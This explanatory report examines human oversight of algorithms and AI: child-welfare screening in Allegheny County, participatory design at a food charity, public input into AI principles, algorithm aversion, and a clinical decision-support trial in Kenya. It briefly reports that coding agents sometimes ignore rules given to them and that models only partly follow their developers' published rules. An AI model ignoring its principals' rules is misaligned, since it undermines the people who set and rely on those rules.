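Investigators' findings provide a separate check, because investigators do not see the score and so it could not have influenced them directly. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

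One weakness is that some records changed after the original call, such as when staff identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. If investigations led to these changes, the changes could have raised the recalculated scores of families that staff had chosen to investigate, making the screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes probably affected scores less than the fault did.

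### What screeners knew about the families

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. Staff said the score did not properly account for the allegation or recent events. In one case, a family had a score of 20 and a long history of using public mental-health services. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would serve no purpose.

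In another case, a caller said a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool displayed a low-risk notice, but the screener planned to recommend an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

Nine of the 13 staff thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with a long history of public services and underestimated it for those without one. The county has records of public therapy, for example, but not of private therapy. Staff could be wrong about how this affects scores, because the county's documentation stated that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families.

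Information that staff dismiss as irrelevant may also be useful for prediction. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who saw no relevance in a prison sentence from ten years earlier. That is a reasonable view of one family, but a screener can't tell from experience alone whether old convictions help predict harm across many cases.

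Screeners and the tool also assessed different things. Screeners looked for immediate dangers, such as a home without food or a parent on drugs, while the tool predicted what would happen over two years. A screener can therefore accept the prediction and still decide that the family does not need an investigation now.

### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues also compared the decisions staff made with those the tool would have made alone. They assumed that the tool would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, although the county never planned to use it this way. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, corrected the original figures:

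| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating many more children, which could explain part of its larger gap. But the conclusion is the same under a stricter rule of investigating only children with high-risk notices, which would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

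Some staff said they deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they did not consider race at all. The researchers had shown them statistics on the racial gap before asking about fairness, which may have influenced their answers. The racial gap in staff decisions also hardly changed after they began using the tool, so they may have kept deciding much as before.

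A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger on average, equal rates would leave more of them unprotected. The comparison shows that staff reduced the gap the tool alone would have produced, but it doesn't show that each decision to overrule the tool was right.

### A smaller gap where overruling is harder

The newest evaluation, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, compares staff decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

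For scores of 18 to 20, the reduction was 6 points, about 65% of the gap that remained after accounting for differences between the reports. Most of these reports have a high-risk notice, so dismissing them requires a supervisor's approval. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

This complicates the case for letting staff overrule the tool freely. Staff discretion made decisions less unequal than the tool alone would have, but limiting that discretion seems to have made them less unequal than when staff decided alone.

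Staff also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that staff dismissed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families.

The study was not randomised, so other changes in the county could explain some of these results. Two of its three authors built the tool and still work with the county. The study also found a larger change in the racial gap than the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, which showed a change of less than one point. Stapleton and colleagues counted children instead of reports and covered a shorter period.

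An earlier evaluation by Stanford researchers points in the same direction but is less certain. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the racial gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The period with the tool also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes it as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using an algorithm in its child-protection system, and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about race.

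### Mistakes that nobody discovers

The county learns more about a child's situation if it investigates the family, but if it dismisses the report, it usually learns nothing more unless someone calls again. Suppose staff dismiss 100 high-risk reports, and 10 of the children are in serious danger. If teachers or neighbours report only 3 of those 10 again, 97 dismissals will look correct in the records, although only 90 were.

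A second report does not prove that the first dismissal was wrong. Cheng and colleagues observed a case in which divorced parents had reported each other three times and none of the allegations had been confirmed. Removal is also a poor measure of whether a screening decision was right. One screener pointed out that the county's involvement makes removal more likely, because only the county can remove a child.

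The accuracy figures depend on how researchers handle the data. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was more accurate than staff in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but staff were more accurate in the corrected data (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that their analysis could not establish which was better.

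Screeners can't easily learn from their mistakes because they rarely find out what happened to a family. In the pooled experiments, people and AI together tended to do better when the people received such feedback. The county could investigate a random sample of dismissed reports to find missed cases, but this would subject more families to intrusive visits.

### Information, time and authority

A person can usefully overrule a system only if they can tell when it is wrong. Someone who sees only the score has no basis for accepting one score of 18 and rejecting another. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with the phone call and the family's records, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment had to judge commands for a project that was not their own.

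The screeners also had time to read the records, and supervisors had the authority to dismiss even a high-risk report. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but could not test them separately. They also ask whether staff who have always worked with the score would do as well.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that organisational pressure also affected how much workers relied on the score, so formal authority to overrule it may not be enough.

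An explanation of the score, such as a screen showing "earlier investigations: 0", might have exposed the fault immediately. But staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which would have removed their independent check.

Independent information can also make people too ready to dismiss a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. These objections may be sound, but people can make them about any score they dislike.

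A randomised trial suggests that a score can help even when staff have their own information. *Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, describes the trial, which gave child-protection workers in a Colorado county access to a similar tool for some cases but not others. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other aspects of the allegation.

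Michigan's unemployment agency went much further than Allegheny and removed human review from many decisions. From October 2013, its MiDAS software could find people guilty of benefit fraud without an employee examining the case. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 of these automatic decisions, made up to August 2015, and found that 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 fraud decisions in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows that staff involvement alone did not make the decisions reliable.

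## Involving people in design and training

Allegheny County's call screeners judge one family at a time. People can also take part before a system handles any cases, by setting its rules or supplying the judgements it learns from. This work takes their time only once, no matter how many cases the system later decides.

A food charity let its employees, donors, volunteers and recipients set the rules for sharing out donations. In a simulation, an algorithm based on those rules distributed food more evenly than employees had. Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about 1,000 members of the public how their AI models should behave, but the companies decided which suggestions to use.

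### Who decides where donated food goes

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue takes surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation. Dispatchers, who may each handle more than 100 donations on a busy day, often picked whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

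*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project to design an algorithm for a charity that wanted to save dispatchers time and spread donations more evenly. The people affected decided how much farther a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, which is a question of values.

The project began with 23 participants: 3 employees, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. One of the volunteer participants was a couple. The researchers paid $10 an hour, and 15 participants completed every stage. Most had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

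### Turning preferences into votes

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as driving time, the poverty rate in their neighbourhood and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software learned from the answers how much weight the participant gave each factor.

For example, one person's model might add a point for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtract a point for every 10 minutes of driving. An organisation 20 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty would score 4 − 2 = 2. One 5 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the more distant organisation would rank higher.

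Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their rules with a model learned from their answers, 10 preferred the learned model and 5 preferred their rules. The method affected what people appeared to want. One employee's answers prioritized driving time, while the rules she wrote prioritized poverty and income.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the available organisations, and the software combines the rankings with a voting method called the Borda count. With *m* organisations, the first in each ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they proposed giving employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

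Suppose three organisations could take a load of bread, and everyone within a group ranks them the same way:

| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points a vote) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | Pantry | School club | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | School club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | School club | Shelter | Pantry |
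| Donors | 11 | Shelter | School club | Pantry |

The school club gets 46 + 24 + 38 + 11 = 119 points, the pantry 92 and the shelter 89. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win with 46 votes. Under the Borda count, the winner is the school club, which every group finds acceptable.

The software takes about five seconds to rank the organisations. It shows a dispatcher the top 12 and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. The dispatcher therefore remains in the loop for every delivery, but starts from a shortlist that reflects other people's priorities.

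### Fairness, distance and trust

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
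| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm made deliveries fairer without making them longer, probably because the dispatchers had been choosing from memory and often returned to the same organisations. Choosing at random would have spread deliveries even more equally (a Gini index of 32) but would not have favoured poorer areas.

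The simulation could not test whether organisations would accept the food or whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations. It also did not compare the participants' algorithm with one that engineers had designed alone. Engineers who set out to spread donations evenly might have achieved similar figures, so the gains are not clear evidence that participation caused them. The participants contributed a decision about how to balance distance against need.

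In interviews, all the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. But the study had no comparison group, and the interviewers belonged to the team that had built the system. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its employees gave less weight to poverty than she did. The interviews covered only attitudes, and the team had not yet tested whether people would use the algorithm in daily work.

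The process also showed employees where they had been wrong or divided. They had believed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. Employees also disagreed with one another about whether to favour larger organisations, which they hadn't realised. The charity could have acted on both discoveries without using the algorithm.

### From ratings to written principles

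Developers use similar comparisons to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model learns from these choices how to score answers, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many datasets assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Although the raters don't set any rules, their judgments and weaknesses influence millions of later answers.

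Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces some of these ratings with written principles. An AI model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and developers train on those choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the choices of individual raters.

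The company developing an AI model usually writes the list of principles the model is trained to follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

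The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not meet. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. An agent with access to email could, so moderators might have to keep that statement today.

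### Choosing principles that both groups accept

Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted and scored each statement for "group-aware consensus". With two groups, this score is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers used it to choose which statements to keep, rather than relying on popularity alone.

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A second statement, supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other, scores about 0.77. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would become a principle.

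*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. The consensus score partly addresses this objection, because a sizeable minority can block a statement. But it protects only the groups that the software identifies, so a minority spread evenly across both groups would still be outvoted.

The researchers also made choices that no participant voted on. They set the cutoff so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful".

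About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. Both models scored about 72% on a broad test of knowledge and 85% on school mathematics. People who talked to both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were.

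The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's list in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was especially large for disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined to answer political opinion questions more often.

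These differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity and disability. But a company could have written the same principles itself, so the experiment measures the effect of this list more than the effect of consulting the public. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. *SpecEval* (2025) later audited 16 models against their developers' published rules and found that the models followed the rules only in part.

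*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one principle from the public's list in its later models, even though the two lists differed considerably.

### OpenAI's survey and newer datasets

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to compare the rules with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers using the Model Spec.

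People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement may partly reflect the human preferences used in the model's training, not just the content of the rules.

OpenAI tried using both an AI model and a researcher to turn disagreements into proposed changes. The AI model could process all the responses quickly, but it missed that people wanted AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the researcher noticed when reading the responses. Reading every response by hand would become impractical with many more participants.

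LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main outcomes:

| What participants supported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Clarified the rule |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused, because of the risk of mass political targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed a decision |

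These were changes to a document, and OpenAI's account includes no test of a model before and after them. In a later version, published in October, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons, including that training can lag behind new rules and can never cover every situation. With that post, the company released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the rules.

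Other projects collect preferences for any developer to use. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, published in 2026, contains the preferences of about 15,000 people in five countries. It gives developers a wider range of views than a small pool of raters would, but it changes a model only if a developer trains on it.

### Labour, decoration or power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to make a project look fair. They argue that people already take part in AI on a huge scale, mostly without choosing to. Photographers supply training images, and anyone who solves a picture puzzle to prove they are human may be labelling data. Companies profit from this work, often without asking for consent or paying.

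Formal consultation can also give people little real influence. Sloane and colleagues cite city planning, where workshops may be a condition of getting a permit and experts may ignore what residents say. They also note that a company may consult people while a product is small, then sell it in places where it has consulted nobody. Huang and colleagues' list, for instance, came only from US adults, and they caution that other groups might choose differently.

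Participation can give people power if their decisions bind the organisation. Lee and colleagues distinguish mediated participation, in which designers interpret what people say and decide what to do with it, from direct participation, in which people's choices become part of the algorithm. The food charity's project was direct, and its recipients, volunteers and donors together held 54% of the votes, so they could outvote the employees if they agreed with one another. OpenAI's survey was mediated, since OpenAI's staff approve changes to the Model Spec.

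Sloane and colleagues set out conditions for fairer participation:

- People know that they are contributing, can refuse, and receive payment for their work.
- Organisers design the process for the specific setting and include the groups that the system affects.
- Partnerships last, and organisations share what they know and budget for further participation as the product spreads.

The food charity's project met some of these conditions. It paid participants and lasted a year, but left out the people who depend on the food. Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects were one-off consultations, although both released their data so that outsiders could check how the companies had used it.

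A consultation can be useful even if the company can veto the result. OpenAI may have been right to refuse its participants' preference, because they compared answers to individual prompts and may not have considered how millions of tailored political messages might affect an election. But people who can only advise have less power than people who can vote, and a company that calls both "participation" hides the difference. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that projects described as participatory vary widely and share no common principles.

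### Which decisions are still cheap to change

People's power over a system also depends on when they are involved, because a late objection may require developers to redo finished work. The table covers a system like the food charity's from its first plans to its withdrawal.

| Stage | What people can decide | What is still cheap to change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the purpose | Whether an algorithm should share out food at all | Everything, including whether to build it |
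| Setting rules | Which factors count, and who votes | Factors, weights and votes, which exist only on paper |
| Supplying data | Whose preferences the models learn | The questions and the mix of participants, until people have answered |
| Testing | Which results would be unacceptable | Weights and cutoffs, but a missing factor means questioning everyone again |
| Approving release | Whether to launch, where, and with what checks | The size of the launch and the dispatcher's role |
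| Monitoring | Which complaints and results count as failures | Each group's share of the votes, for future deliveries only |
| Withdrawal | When to stop, and what replaces the system | The date, if dispatchers can still do the job without it |

Lee and colleagues describe software that set school start times in Boston and aimed to reduce racial disparities. Its designers had overlooked constraints that mattered to the community, which objected late in the process, and the city never adopted the schedule. Allegheny County changed its tool's purpose after launch by dropping one of its two predictions, but staff had already used that prediction for about two years.

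Designers can keep some decisions easy to change by storing them separately from the trained model. The food charity, for example, could give volunteers more votes by changing one number. A company that trains a principle into a language model can reword the principle quickly, but it has to train the model further to change its behaviour.

In *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, Dekker similarly argues that transparency rules and regulation come too late to shape an algorithm, and that officials and members of the public should help develop it. Dekker's example is a tool that estimates a refugee camp's population so that the camp gets the right supplies.

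### Errors that early decisions cannot catch

People can't foresee every case, however well they choose the rules. Suppose a shelter's freezer breaks on the morning that a shop donates 200 frozen meals. All 23 models might rank the shelter first, because none of them includes the state of its freezer. Adding more participants would not help, but a dispatcher who has just spoken to the shelter could send the meals elsewhere.

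Early decisions also do not fix faults in the data, such as the missing records that led to wrong scores in Allegheny County. Screeners could notice these errors only by reading individual files. Rules given to coding agents in advance can also fail, because the agents sometimes ignore them.

Almost all the participants in the food project wanted a dispatcher to keep the final decision. One employee said a dispatcher might know that the people at one organisation love peaches and make peach pies, information the computer would never have. But a dispatcher with 100 donations to place in a day may develop approval fatigue. The charity could check for this by occasionally placing a closed organisation at the top of the list.

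## Whether a say in the decision makes people use AI

Designers often let people keep the final decision, as in the food project, hoping this will make them accept and use the system. Experiments partly support this. In one, 47% of people chose to rely on an algorithm whose answers they could not change, compared with about 70% when they could change the answers slightly.

People who say they trust a system may not use it, and those who do use it may not follow its advice even when the advice is right. At clinics in Kenya, clinicians had the final say on every decision and fully followed only a fifth of an AI assistant's most serious warnings, although experts judged more than nine in ten of the warnings to be sound.

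### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing air passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same information. Participants then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

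In four of the experiments, the researchers varied what people saw before they chose. Some saw the model's predictions next to the correct answers, some made predictions themselves and learned the answers, some did both, and some did neither.

People made larger errors than the model in every experiment, by 15–29% on the student task and 90–97% on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing a person's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose that person. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Those 610 were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment this difference could be due to chance.

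Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right when people averaged about 2.

Participants' stated confidence poorly predicted their choices. After seeing the model's results, they reported about as much confidence in the model as in the person, but most still chose the person.

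### A small right to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its predictions. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average, and let them choose between using the model and relying only on themselves. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its predictions.

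| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory experiment | Chose the model, online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 points on each prediction | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points on each prediction | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 points on each prediction | Not tested | 68% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants, including a group that could use the model's predictions however they liked, and the online experiment had 816. Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could change each prediction by 2 points as when they could change it by 10. In both experiments, people who could make changes also predicted more accurately than those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all.

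They were more accurate because more of them used the model, and their changes added little. A third experiment, with 818 people, shows this. After a first round of predictions and feedback, participants chose a method for the second round:

| Method in the second round | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
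| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. People picked their own method, so the groups may also have differed in skill.

Suppose a model's predictions are off by 18 points on average, and those of people working alone by 25. If 47% of people use the model, the average error is 21.7 points. If letting people make small changes to the model's predictions raises that share to 70%, and the changes neither help nor hurt accuracy, the average error falls to 20.1. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the average error would be 18.

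The right to adjust is therefore most useful when people are free to refuse the model. An employer who can require staff to use it might get more accurate predictions by allowing no changes, but would lose some goodwill. In the third experiment, people who had to use the model unchanged in the first round were less satisfied than those who could adjust it. They were also less willing to use it unchanged in the second round (12%, compared with 30%), perhaps because they had made no predictions of their own and so had not seen their own errors.

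The effect also appears when the predictions come from a person. In a further experiment, letting people change predictions by up to 5 points raised the share who chose an algorithm's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. People may want some control over any advice they know to be imperfect.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, Allegheny County's call screeners had information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases. A tight limit on adjustments would have stopped the screeners from correcting scores that were far too low.

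### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. The researchers told some that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

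(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they thought it came from people. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45% of the way by changing to 152. Participants also relied more on an algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result on attraction, and the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

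Differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict:

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Had people seen the algorithm make errors? | Some groups had | No |
| What was the alternative to the algorithm? | Usually their own judgement | Usually advice from other people |
| What did people decide? | Whose predictions to use for the bonus | Usually how far to move their own estimate |

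The first difference probably matters most. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model's errors also tended to choose it, or were evenly divided. To test the second difference, Logg and colleagues gave the airline task to 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

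The experiments suggest that people start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms but lose it quickly once they see them make mistakes. Staff who use a system every day will eventually see it fail, so the 2015 findings are more relevant to them. The 2019 findings apply better where people rarely learn the outcome, as in many child-welfare decisions.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In another of the 2019 experiments, people moved only 34% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate based on the guesses of 314 people, although adopting it completely would have made them more accurate. When 70 US national-security specialists and 301 members of the public made the same forecasts, the specialists gave less weight to all advice. With advice from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate than the public, though this result rests on only three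 forecasts.

*In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when they chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many people switched to it, but many others did not change their minds.

### An assistant that interrupts the clinician

People in these experiments used an algorithm for a few minutes and had little at stake. There is evidence from months of real work with AI Consult, an assistant built by Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, treat most patients there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built and tested the assistant.

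The first version, from 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version checks the patient's record in the background whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. It then shows one of three signals:

- A green tick means it has found no problem.
- A yellow bell means it has a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read.
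- A red pop-up means it has a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. This reverses the usual oversight arrangement, because the clinician does the work while the AI monitors it and interrupts.

Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the treatment to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also made the red warnings less sensitive to gaps in a patient's history, to avoid interrupting too often.

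From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
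| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

In the later period, clinicians with AI Consult made about 6 fewer diagnostic errors and 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits than those without it. But they spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for the others. That is roughly an extra hour of work for each diagnostic error avoided, although clinicians also avoided other errors in that hour.

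The doctors judged written notes, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to act on warnings

The assistant's effect on diagnosis and treatment grew after the first month because clinicians started to act on its warnings. At first, displaying the warnings changed very little. Clinicians with AI Consult ended 35–40% of their visits with an unresolved red warning, about the same as clinicians without it, for whom the software recorded the warnings but did not display them.

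Penda then appointed respected clinicians at each clinic to coach their colleagues. It also held training sessions on real cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care. Managers told clinicians how they compared with their peers in acting on red warnings, and the comparison surprised many of them. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the assistant and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

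Clinicians had the same right to overrule AI Consult before and after this change, so that right can't explain why they used it more. But Penda also made the software faster and improved the warnings during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of better software. Coaching also did not work for everyone. Among the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved, the rate of unresolved warnings rose again towards the end.

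The share of visits in which the first check of any section produced a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, but it did not fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, to write notes that satisfy the software, or both.

Missing a warning can have serious consequences. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after AI Consult had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. The researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because warnings did not appear reliably at that time. In the group without the assistant, a young adult with chest pain died after hidden warnings had recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely.

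Following more warnings improves care only if the warnings are right. When the last signal about treatment was red, the doctors found a significant treatment error in 68% of visits, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The colours were informative, but about a third of treatments with a red warning had no significant error, and a clinician who took a green tick as proof of good treatment would miss many errors.

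### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients were feeling roughly a week later. In 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported a larger test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that had not gone away, within 14 days.

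Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, so it matters that the results be adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

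Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public (2026). Many common conditions also clear up by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change the results, says Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

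An expert panel again rated the notes of clinicians with AI Consult more highly, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or the treatment of high blood pressure, so here too records may have improved more than care. The assistant cost 4 cents per patient, and visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The extra time in the first study may have been temporary, or the two studies may have measured visits differently.

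The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and what clinicians did about them:

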